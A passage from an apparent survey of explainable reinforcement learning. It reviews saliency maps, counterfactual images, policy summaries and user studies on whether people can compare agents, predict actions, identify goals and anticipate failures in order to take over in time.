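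*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, which converts Q-values into probabilities and identifies changes that specifically affect the chosen action. For the delivery robot, changing the battery reading to full would cut the probability of charging from almost 1 to 0.48, while removing the parcel would leave it almost unchanged. SARFA would therefore avoid occlusion's mistake. In chess, people found its maps more useful than older ones. However, a map that isolates the right features can still mislead viewers about the agent's aim. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), people using SARFA identified the agent's goal less often than they would have by guessing.

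*Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (2023) describes an extra network that labels the purpose of an action, such as hovering, and produces a saliency map of what mattered for that purpose. The evidence is a set of example images, which don't show whether viewers understand the agent better.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) applies an idea from machine teaching by having the agent select highlights according to what a simulated observer would infer from them. In early tests, the agent highlighted obstacles and areas where it earned rewards and left out areas that would have suggested a different goal. Such a map might communicate the goal well, but it is weaker evidence of what influenced the network, because the agent selected the highlights for their effect on the observer.

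*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares saliency methods on agents playing a custom version of Pong. It reports that LRP put the most relevance on the game's objects, while three other methods put more than 60% of it on the background. The LRP maps look cleaner, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, since an agent could be using the background.

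Huber and colleagues propose reducing the burden on viewers by starting with an ordinary summary and adding maps only on request, with explanatory text. Septon and colleagues replaced maps with reward bars, partly because the bars come from the values the agent uses to choose its actions.

### Showing what would change the decision

A counterfactual image shows a slightly altered scene in which the agent would act differently. When the delivery robot has a low battery and a parcel, the counterfactual for "deliver" is the same situation with a full battery. A saliency map could mark the battery, but it wouldn't show which battery level would lead the robot to deliver.

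In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) generate such images with a method that other researchers use to turn pictures of horses into zebras. They sort recorded screens by the action the agent takes and train two networks together. The generator alters a screen to match a different action, and the discriminator checks whether the screen looks real and which action it matches. The generator must also be able to restore the original screen, which discourages unnecessary changes.

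Five agents took the intended action on 46% to 70% of the new images, compared with 17% to 28% of images from an older method. For one Pac-Man agent, the success rate fell from 59% to 45% when the researchers skipped two data preparation steps, removing duplicate screens and balancing the number of examples for each action.

They then tested the images as part of a strategy summary. Participants saw five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states for each of three Pac-Man agents. One agent mainly pursued blue ghosts, another mainly pursued power pills, and the third mainly avoided ghosts. Two groups could also move a slider to turn each state into a counterfactual, made with the new method for one group and the older method for the other. A control group saw only the states. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent.

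| Group | People analysed | Agents understood (out of 3) | Satisfaction after this task (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 | Not higher than control |

The new images improved understanding compared with both no counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038). Each group began with 30 people, but the study excluded people who had not looked at any counterfactuals. This rule could not apply to the control group, so the GANterfactual-RL group may have had more diligent participants.

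The benefit is also surprising because the images changed the Pac-Man agents' actions as intended only about half the time. An image might still show which object matters even if the change is too small to alter the agent's decision, but a viewer can't tell which images are wrong.

Better understanding did not help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that making this choice also requires knowledge of the game, because an agent that survives longer may earn fewer points than one that hunts ghosts. Participants were no more satisfied with the new counterfactuals than with the states alone, and the one-sided test (p = 0.996) suggests they were less satisfied. Some complained about visual errors in the images.

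Huber and colleagues compare these results favourably with the earlier study of saliency maps. But the studies used different agents and scoring rules, and one used still images while the other used video. A fair comparison would put both kinds of overlay on the same states.

### Other local explanations beside a global one

*xSRL* (2024) uses local explanations other than overlays. It combines them with global explanations of agents that have to avoid danger, and applies them to the states with the highest estimated risk. In user studies with 270 people, participants answered more accurately with global explanations alone than with local ones alone, both for unsafe agents (60% against 48%) and for safe ones (74% against 69%). This fits the Pac-Man result, in which the choice of states mattered more than the detail added to each one.

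*CausalXRL* (2026) pairs a global graph of causes with smaller, local causal models of particular decisions. Participants rated whether each contained enough information, giving the global graph 3.75 out of 5 and the local models 4.38. The global graph did not show the direction of each influence, which some users might want. Participants also gave the local models 4.00 for helping them anticipate the agents' next moves, but this measures how well they felt they could predict the agents, not how often they were right.

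## Do summaries help people compare agents, predict actions and identify goals?

Researchers who test whether people understand an agent usually measure one of three abilities: telling a better agent from a worse one, predicting an agent's next action, or naming its goal. They often call all three "understanding", but a person can have one ability without the others.

Comparing agents, predicting their actions and identifying their goals require different knowledge. Someone who sees one of two delivery robots stranded twice with a flat battery can guess which robot is better without knowing when either will charge. Someone who has learned a robot's rules can predict that it will charge when its battery is low, but not whether its designers penalised it for running flat or rewarded it for each timely charge. Someone who knows that the designers rewarded deliveries and penalised flat batteries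 still doesn't know at what battery level the robot will turn back.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) found such a split in an experiment with two agents that had to shoot a dragon in a small grid world, where trees and walls could block the way. One agent walked around walls to keep costs down, and the other chopped through them to save time. For each agent, participants saw ten situations and counterfactual versions of them. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations shown without any explanation.

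The researchers analysed answers from 121 people. Those who saw RACCER's counterfactuals, which the agent could reach in a few steps, predicted 76% of actions correctly. But when asked which agent would keep costs low and which would finish quickly, they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL, the older image-altering method, were worse at predicting (71%, p = 0.019) but no worse at choosing (59%). The two agents differed mainly in how they dealt with walls, so people could presumably predict most of their actions without noticing this difference.

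### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips of important moments, on three Pac-Man agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Online participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents each time they picked the better agent. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents using every type of summary in their experiment.

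In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and the first clips of each agent's play. The odds of a correct choice (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) were 12.09 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first clips, and 2.38 times higher than with random clips. If people were right half the time with random clips, they would be right 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

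The larger ratio is less impressive because the first clips misled people about the easiest pair. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat them only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while random clips were enough to distinguish the weakest from the strongest.

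The second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which also avoids showing similar moments. This time both versions of HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips across all pairs, with odds ratios of 3.06 for the basic version and 5.15 for the diverse version. On the hardest pair, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times higher with the diverse version than with the basic version (p = 0.007). The two versions did not differ significantly on the other pairs.

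Participants' comments help explain the result for the hardest pair. The diverse summary of the weakest agent included a clip in which a ghost caught Pac-Man, and people often gave this as their reason for choosing the other agent. One clip can therefore have a large effect on the result. The random clips varied between participants, but each agent apparently had only one HIGHLIGHTS summary, so the experiment cannot fully separate the quality of the method from luck in the clips it selected. Testing more agents, rather than more people, would help with this problem.

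### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, which can hide the differences between two good agents. Both may rate the same moments as important and act alike in them. Amitai and Amir therefore designed an algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, that looks for situations in which two agents choose different actions:

1. Run one agent, the leader, in a simulator, and check at every step which action the other agent would take.
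2. When the actions differ, let the second agent act on its own for h steps and record where it ends up. Then return to the moment of disagreement and continue with the leader.
3. Rank the disagreements by importance and keep the top k, skipping clips that overlap too much or that start or end in the same state.
4. Swap the agents' roles and repeat, because the leader determines which situations arise.

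The ranking uses the combined values described earlier, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If V(s) is the sum of both agents' values for state s, and the leader reaches s₁ after h steps while the other agent reaches s₂, the importance of the disagreement is

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Suppose two delivery robots each have a parcel and a half-full battery. One charges first and is soon on its way with a full battery, a state that one robot values at 0.8 and the other at 0.7. The other sets off at once and ends up far from the charger with little power, a state they value at 0.3 and 0.2. The importance of this disagreement is the difference between the summed values, (0.8 + 0.7) − (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. Importance measures how much a single disagreement matters, not how often such disagreements occur. An agent that does better in the five most important disagreements could still be worse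 overall if it does slightly worse in hundreds of minor ones.

Amitai and Amir tested the summaries with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, one with limited vision averaged 55,000, and one with less training averaged 50,000. As in the Pac-Man experiments, participants picked the better agent of each pair. People who saw summaries of the agents' disagreements chose correctly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, both on the two pairs that included the best agent (p < 0.001) and on the remaining pair (p = 0.018). The HIGHLIGHTS group often rejected the best agent. Amitai and Amir suspect this was because of a single clip in which the frog hopped between logs and looked indecisive.

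Disagreement summaries had no such clear advantage when people had to judge what an agent prioritised. In a second study, 45 people compared pairs of agents that drove on a simulated motorway and said which agent showed more of a certain trait. People gave significantly better answers with disagreement summaries for one pair (p = 0.014). This was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of a car that had learned to keep its distance happened to show it only in the right-hand lane, where a different agent was rewarded for driving. On a question about the other pair, people did somewhat worse with disagreement summaries, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.187).

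The Frogger study also changed both how clips were chosen and how they were laid out. The disagreement clips showed both agents on one screen in the same situation, while the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed each agent in a separate video, so the layout alone might have helped.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides evidence that the choice of situation matters too. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid world with coloured balls and lava. The system then proposed replacing the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Participants watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change. Some saw them on the grid they had just used, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and had to accept every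 update.

Solomon and colleagues analysed data from 280 people and counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 grids. People who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly more often than those who saw a random grid (p < 0.001) or the familiar grid (p = 0.003). The side-by-side layout cannot explain these differences because all three groups had it.

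The benefit was greatest when an update made the agent worse. In those cases, people who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw the familiar grid. Accepting every update would have been right in about 65% of all cases but in none of the harmful ones. The familiar grid, however, made people better at judging whether the agent had improved on that grid.

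However, the system found the most revealing grid by calculating both policies' scores with the same reward participants had to judge by. A system that can do this could tell people which policy scored higher. Amitai and Amir's rule is easier to apply when nobody can calculate the right answer, because it uses only the agents' own values.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) takes a similar approach to coding agents. Three agents continue from the same point in one of the participant's past sessions with a coding agent, while a simulated user replies on the participant's behalf. Participants predict which agent will do best, read the three replays side by side, and rank the agents before learning which was which. Participants saw differences in how the agents asked questions, listened and explained their work, and these differences affected their preferences. Some participants also planned to steer agents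 differently, for example by giving them context earlier. The rankings measure preference, so they don't show whether participants identified the agent that does the best work.

### Predicting the next action

A high score for predicting actions means little without a baseline. In the policy graph described earlier, the delivery robot spends 40% of its steps fetching, 40% delivering and 20% charging. Guessing randomly among the three actions would be right 33% of the time. But someone who knows only that the robot's job is to deliver parcels would expect it to deliver when it has one and fetch when it doesn't, and would be right 80% of the time without knowing that it ever charges.

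The table compares results from several methods with chance and with the alternative that each study tested.

| Study | What people saw | Correct | Alternative in the same study | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues, HIV task | Examples chosen for copying | 45% | 33% with examples chosen for inferring rewards | 25% |
| Lage and colleagues, grid task | Examples chosen for copying | 38% | 37% with examples chosen for inferring rewards | 20% |
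| McCalmon and colleagues, Mountain Car | Policy graph with written labels | 87% | 3% with no graph | 33% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, dragon game | Reachable counterfactuals | 76% | 71% with older counterfactuals | At most 17% |

People beat chance with every method in the second column, but only McCalmon and colleagues included a group that saw no explanation. The car's counterintuitive strategy misled that group. In the dragon game, the rules alone suggest what a competent agent will do in many situations, such as shooting when it has a clear line to the dragon. Every group in that study saw counterfactuals, so it isn't clear how much of the 71% or 76% came from the explanations.

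The choice of test states also affects the baseline score. Gajcin and Dusparic first selected states with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but in most of these the agent's best action was to shoot. Someone who always answered "shoot" would have scored well, so they made the selection more varied.

Studies with stricter baselines have had mixed results. Neither reward bars nor saliency maps made people reliably better at predicting Anderson and colleagues' tank agent than seeing its actions alone. The driving examples that Huang and colleagues first selected were not clearly better than random ones. But people predicted Zhang and colleagues' rescue robots better with explanations based on a decision tree than with no explanation.

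Some tests measure whether people can read an explanation rather than whether they have learned how the agent behaves. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked them to work out its action in four situations. Each branch compares a number, such as "feature 13", with a threshold. The features come from a neural network and have no stated meaning, so a careful reader could answer every question without knowing anything about Pac-Man. In the study of robot teams by Boggess and colleagues, people could likewise look at an explanation of the tasks while answering which ones could come next. Such tests are reasonable for operators who can consult a guide, but they provide little evidence of how well people understand the agent without one.

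*CausalXRL* reports a more demanding test, in which eight experienced strategy-game players watched a small war game and predicted what would happen a few steps later. All eight were right when they could see a causal model of the current situation, compared with four when they could see importance scores for each feature and look back at earlier states. Each player worked under both conditions, with different questions. If each answered one question per condition, four did better with the causal model and none did worse. By chance alone, four such differences would all favor the same condition one time in eight, so *CausalXRL* rightly calls its results exploratory.

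### Naming the goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve over a whole game. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its best strategy was to lose a life quickly.

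The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed them four kinds of explanation:

- **Similar situation:** a video of what the agent did from a similar position during training.
- **Expected rewards:** a chart and a written description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps.
- **Next action:** a sentence describing what the agent would do next.
- **Saliency map:** an image made with SARFA.

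Each person answered four questions with each explanation, choosing from the four goals and rating their confidence. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In the table, "confident" includes answers that people rated very confident.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
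| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video helped people identify each of the four goals more often than chance. With the video, accuracy ranged from 41% for dots to 69% for energy pills and ghosts, and people often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that pursued pills and ghosts. The two strategies overlap, since an agent on its way to an energy pill also eats the dots in its path.

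When shown expected rewards, people identified the agent that had to lose a life 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs. Descriptions of the next action seemed to help with the survival goal (46.5%), but people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this explanation, so some of the correct answers probably reflect a preference for that option. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, although the overall score was too close to 25% to show that the maps were worse than guessing.

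None of the four explanations was a global summary, since each began from a single moment in the game. The most successful one was the most like a clip from a policy summary because it showed the agent's behaviour over time, which is indirect evidence for summaries. However, the study had no group that only watched the agents play, so it can't show that finding a similar situation works better than ordinary video. The Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues offers more direct support, since important and varied clips helped people identify what mattered to each agent better than random clips did.

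Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that four questions per explanation were few. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly. This made the task harder in a realistic way, because an agent that is bad at surviving can look like one that is trying to die. But the task was easier than a real investigation in one way, because participants chose from a list that contained the right answer. An auditor has no such list and may never think of the agent's actual goal.

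### What the tests reward

Most of these studies used simple games that people can learn in a few minutes. This gives researchers a known right answer, but it also lets participants rely on common sense about the game. Most participants were online workers with no stake in the agent beyond a small bonus. Expertise in AI may not have affected the results much, at least for identifying goals. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants' age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and Ms. Pac-Man together explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

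The choice of agents is a more serious limitation. Researchers deliberately made the agents different by varying their training time, vision or rewards. Amitai and Amir left out the pair of motorway agents whose rewards were most alike. Someone choosing between two commercial systems may face a much closer comparison, and each system may be better in different situations. Amitai and Amir point out that there may be no objectively better agent. For example, one passenger may want the safest possible car, while another accepts a little more risk to arrive sooner.

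The usual measure of success in comparisons also favours summaries that show skill. Participants in the Pac-Man experiments had to pick the agent with the higher average score, and they often chose the one they had seen luring and eating ghosts. Such clips are useful evidence of skill, but they could mislead someone who cares most about an agent's worst behaviour, because the agent with the higher average score can also have the worse failures.

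### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether a summary helped them. In the second Pac-Man experiment, participants chose better agents when they watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries than when they watched random clips, but they were no more confident. The same happened in the first experiment with the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, the only pair for which HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips. Amir and Amir suspect that a short summary can seem sufficient because viewers don't know what it left out.

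Other studies also found that people's ratings did not match their performance. People who saw disagreement summaries of Frogger agents were much more accurate than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, but no more confident or satisfied. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, people were about equally satisfied whether they saw the familiar grid or the one that best revealed the difference. Those who saw the familiar grid felt they had a better view of how their feedback had changed the agent, but were much worse at spotting harmful updates. Gajcin and Dusparic found that people rated RACCER's explanations as more useful and complete than the older ones, even though RACCER's explanations did not help them choose between agents.

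Towers and colleagues' results show overconfidence more directly. With descriptions of the next action, people gave more than half of their answers confidently, but only 28% of these answers were right. Very confident answers were right 21% of the time, slightly below chance. Confidence was more informative with the videos of similar situations, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. So people's confidence can reflect how much they know, but apparently only when the explanation has given them useful information.

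People's ratings of how well they understood each explanation did not reliably show which ones helped them answer correctly. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5), although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They gave their lowest rating to the expected rewards, which led to the second-highest accuracy.

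## Do summaries help people anticipate failures and take over in time?

A person who supervises an agent needs to anticipate its failures, which means predicting the situations in which it will do badly. Suppose the delivery robot completes 95 of every 100 deliveries and fails the other five on a steep ramp. Knowing only the success rate, a supervisor can decide how far to trust the robot in general, but a supervisor who also knows about the ramp can leave the robot alone on flat floors and take over at the ramp.

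A direct test would be to show people new situations and ask whether the agent will fail in each. The hit rate is the share of real failures that they predict, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that they mistake for failures. Someone who predicts failure every time scores 100% on both. People know something about where an agent fails only if their hit rate is higher than their false-alarm rate.

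### Appropriate trust and the argument from three cases

Huang and colleagues summarize a policy with critical states, in which the agent strongly prefers a few actions. They designed these summaries to give people appropriate trust in a robot, meaning trust that matches what it can do in each situation. People who trust a robot too little interfere unnecessarily, while too much trust leads them to rely on it in situations it can't handle. A supervisor should take control when the choice of action matters and the robot either doesn't treat the state as critical or would choose the wrong action.

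Their argument for showing critical states assumes that the viewer has seen the robot's critical states and approved its actions in them. Any situation that comes up later then falls into one of three cases:

- The viewer doesn't think the choice of action matters, and so has no reason to take over.
- The viewer and the robot both treat the situation as critical. The viewer has approved the robot's actions in such situations and should leave it alone.
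- Only the viewer treats the situation as critical. The robot doesn't distinguish sharply between good and bad actions there, so the viewer should take over at once.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose summary shows that it considers it critical to stop for red lights, for pedestrians on a crosswalk and for empty crosswalks. One passenger might refuse to ride in it, because stopping for an empty crosswalk is a mistake. Another might accept the ride but prepare to take over if someone crosses the road elsewhere, because the summary included no such case.

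### Pong: how people react to errors in a summary

To test how people respond to flawed summaries, Huang and colleagues made up sets of critical states for the video game Pong, each with at most one error. They recruited 72 people online and divided them into six groups. One group saw a correct set, one saw a set with a wrong action, one saw a set missing an important state, and two saw different sets that each included an unimportant state. The last group saw no states and read only that the policy wins 95% of its games. Participants then said whether they would take control in six situations, only two of which were critical.

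A visibly wrong action sharply reduced people's trust, their willingness to use the policy and their belief that it could manage without help (p < 0.0001 for each, compared with the correct set). Sets with missing or unnecessary critical states had no significant effect on these ratings. People who saw those sets tended to take control more often in the two critical situations, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11).

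Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still took control in a critical situation, although the summary had shown the policy handling similar situations well. According to the three-case argument, they should have left the policy in control. They seem to have responded mainly to the danger of the situation and to have been only partly reassured by the summary. However, with about 12 people per group, the study could have missed moderate effects.

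### Driving: better calibration or more trust?

The driving study used critical states from real trained policies. Sixty people each judged two policies that steered a car through slower traffic on a simulated motorway. The better policy crashed about once per 700 steps, and the other, which had less training, crashed about once per 640. The less trained policy also failed in a few simple situations that the better one handled. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw random states, and a third watched each policy drive for a minute. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

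Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also tended to favour the better policy, but not significantly. However, they were less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy.

Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states both increase trust and help people calibrate it. The difference between the policies gives only limited support to the claim about calibration. They defined appropriate trust as trusting the better policy more, and their main test combined all seven critical situations. Someone could pass it by noticing that one policy made odd choices and becoming more cautious with it everywhere. Two of the test situations were ones that only the better policy could handle. A stricter test would check whether people took over from the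 worse policy more in those two situations than in the ones it could handle.

The overall fall in interventions could be good or bad. Suppose a policy fails in two of the seven situations. A person who takes over in four of the seven at random will prevent 1.1 failures on average, and one who takes over in three will prevent 0.9. Intervening less is an improvement only if people mostly stop intervening where the policy would have succeeded. The summaries may have improved people's judgement of which policy was better while making them too relaxed about both.

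The study also compared only one pair of policies. Two of the critical states shown for the worse policy were visibly unnecessary, and another pair might not have offered such clear clues. Huang and colleagues ask whether people should trust a policy that performs well in training but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect it will fail in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

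### What the argument requires of the viewer

The three-case argument works only if the viewer knows the task well enough to recognise a critical situation. Huang and colleagues consider this likely for drivers or factory supervisors, but less so for more complex tasks. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot. Novices intervened early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. After taking over, experts steered it away from places where it was likely to fail, but the others often sent it on unnecessary detours. Knowing the task therefore affects both when people take control and what they do afterwards.

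The viewer must also generalise correctly from a few states to the rest, which is hard. People in the study by Lage and colleagues correctly predicted an agent's actions in new states less than half the time. Huang and colleagues suggest modelling how people generalise and adding states to the summary, critical or not, that would correct their mistakes.

Viewers may find it hardest to notice what a summary leaves out. In Pong, people who saw a set of states without an important one did not rate the policy significantly lower. Even a viewer who notices a gap can't be sure why it is there. The driving summary showed one state from each cluster of similar ones, so a braking car could be missing because the policy ignored it, because it shared a cluster with the state that was shown, or because it never appeared in the recordings.

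The argument also doesn't hold for every policy, even if the viewer makes no mistakes. An agent can act well in a situation without rating it as critical, and the viewer would then take over for no reason. For example, Grushin and colleagues found that a Pong agent won easily despite underestimating the importance of some moments. An agent can also rate a situation as critical and choose the wrong action. If the summary omitted that situation, the viewer might wrongly assume that the agent could handle it.

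### Searching for a fault with clips

In other studies, researchers tell people that an agent has a fault and ask them to find it. To test ASQ-IT, which lets users request clips, Amitai and colleagues built a car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. It then switched to a policy for hitting other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two examples and guessed what triggered the change. Eight then checked their guesses with ASQ-IT, and the other five checked theirs by watching up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, which show important and varied moments.

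Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users included the exact trigger in their first guesses, but only one gave it as a final answer. Three rejected it for a broader answer that was only partly right. Of the eight ASQ-IT users, two included it at first and four gave it at the end. ASQ-IT users could request clips of the suspected trigger and then of similar situations without it. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users could not, and one objected that even 100 more videos would not help "because I need to refute". Their clips also tended to show moments close to a crash and did not always include the event that triggered the change.

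The study had only 13 participants, too few for a statistical comparison, and one of the researchers sat with each of them. It still shows a practical weakness of fixed summaries. Clips of failures can suggest a cause, but people also need to see similar situations in which the agent succeeds.

### After-action review

The US Army developed after-action reviews in the 1970s to assess soldiers after training. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for people who know a task but not AI. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the person then takes these steps:

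1. Say what should happen next.
2. Watch the agent and describe what happened.
3. Explain why it happened, with the help of the agent's own explanation.
4. Say what they would change, and in some versions whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.

People are less likely to simply accept whatever the agent does if they first say what it should do. Dodge and colleagues tried this method with a StarCraft II game in which two players send troops along two lanes. The agent plans by building a tree of possible moves and the game states it predicts would follow. In one study, 11 people saw part of this tree, and another 11 saw only the value of each immediate move. The group with the tree reported nine flaws in the agent's reasoning, and the other group reported four. People with the tree could compare the agent's predictions with what happened next, while the others mostly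 disagreed with its strategy.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then tested whether the review process itself helps. They distinguish a failure, a visibly bad decision, from a fault, the flawed reasoning behind it. Their 65 participants had played strategy games but never taken an AI class. All saw the same explanations, which contained ten faults. One fault was the agent's prediction that the health of a player's base would increase, which the game doesn't allow.

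| Result | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Both improvements in accuracy were significant (p < 0.0001 for the share of faults found and p = 0.046 for the share of correct reports). People who used the review found about three times as many faults. The paper says they were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The review group also spent more time on the task and had to finish one part of the explanation before starting another, so a slower and more orderly search may account for some of the benefit.

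Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, under conditions that should have made them easier to find. The researchers told participants that the agent would lose, exaggerated faults that were too subtle, and showed only parts of the tree that contained faults. Participants could also see the agent's predictions, which a summary of its behaviour would not include.

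In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues write that this research aims to help people decide when they would want an agent to act for them. The experiment came close to testing this but did not ask participants to predict in which later situations the agent would play badly.

### Finding planted mistakes

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, tested an interactive system called LangXRL. It hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's choice of action changes. It then fills in a sentence such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian". Users can also edit what the agent observed and see whether it acts differently.

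In each of two tasks, seven developers looked for ten decisions that the researchers had changed. In simulated driving, they found 87.1% of them with LangXRL and 66.2% with an older system that imitates human explanations. One developer noticed that explanations made sense for normal decisions but not for abnormal ones. An explanation based on the agent's real policy is likely to clash with a planted action, but it might fit the agent's own mistakes perfectly.

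Seven end users also rated whether they knew in which situations the agent would work. The median was 6 out of 7 with LangXRL and 5 with the older system, but the study did not test whether they were right. One participant did identify a specific danger, reporting that the car always ignored bicycles coming from the right. In a separate test, participants drove one car among others that agents controlled. They reached their destination in 90.3% of attempts after using LangXRL and 68.4% after using the older system. This is evidence that they could act on what they had learned, but they could also have succeeded just by driving more carefully, even if they did not know where the agents would fail.

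### Few studies test failure prediction directly

Most recent studies with human participants don't measure whether people can anticipate failures and take over in time. Narayan and Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict a robot's path or next move, whether or not it was about to fail. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study in which 70 people looked for the causes of failures that had already happened. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call for tests based on what people can do instead of how well they think they understand. Their proposed measures include predicting an agent's actions or goals and completing tasks with it, but not predicting where it will fail.

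Boggess and colleagues came closer to testing this in their study of robot teams. Participants saw a map on which the robots had failed to complete a task, with an explanation of the conditions the robots had not met, and then predicted the robots' behaviour on a second map. They did much better with the new explanations than with older ones, which suggests that a good explanation of one failure can help people anticipate another. However, the explanation included the relevant conditions, which a supervisor with a general summary would have to work out alone.

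*ACTER* (2024) offers less encouraging evidence. It explains crashes by showing how a different sequence of actions could have prevented them. After seeing such explanations, people looked at new crashes and tried to identify which earlier action to change and how. They were right 42.59% of the time, compared with 42.22% for people whose explanations had shown which action to change but not what to do instead. The extra detail made people significantly more confident (p = 0.034) but no better at preventing failures.

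### Taking over in time

Even a correct prediction helps only if it comes early enough. Huang and colleagues asked people what they would do in selected situations, so nobody had to take control of a moving car. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots in training and tended to step in after progress had stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the case. The participants had not seen a policy summary, so the study doesn't show whether one would have led them to act earlier.

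*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a person deciding when to take over must pay constant attention and accurately predict the robot's next move. *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a system in which the robot instead asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely. Ten people used it to supervise simulated robots while playing a memory game. Both the robots and the people did better than with the next-best methods, and the people had to intervene less.

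Automatic warnings can also catch many failures without a person watching for them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that warns only when a robot's observations are unusual and its choice of actions is also uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures. Warning on either signal alone would catch more failures and catch them sooner, but would also cause more false alarms. Such systems reduce the need for a supervisor to anticipate every failure, but they warn only while the robot is running, which is too late to help someone decide beforehand which jobs to give it.

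## Why a finite summary can miss failures and wrong goals

Anyone who uses a policy summary to decide which jobs to give an agent relies on a few moments from a limited set of recordings. Suppose the delivery robot crosses wet floors at its usual speed, and sometimes slides and drops its parcel. The recordings may not include this failure, the summary may leave it out even if they do, or the viewer may see it in the summary and not recognise it. More recordings, a different selection rule and a clearer display would each solve only one of these problems.

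### Failures that never occur in the recordings

If the robot drops a parcel on a wet floor in one run out of 1,000, the probability that 50 simulated runs contain no such accident is

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A robot that drops a parcel about once in every 1,000 runs would drop one about every ten days if it made 100 runs a day. Its developers would need to record about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of capturing at least one drop.

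By the earlier calculation, 50 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. A few clips chosen for their importance don't support even that conclusion, because the calculation assumes a random sample of whole runs.

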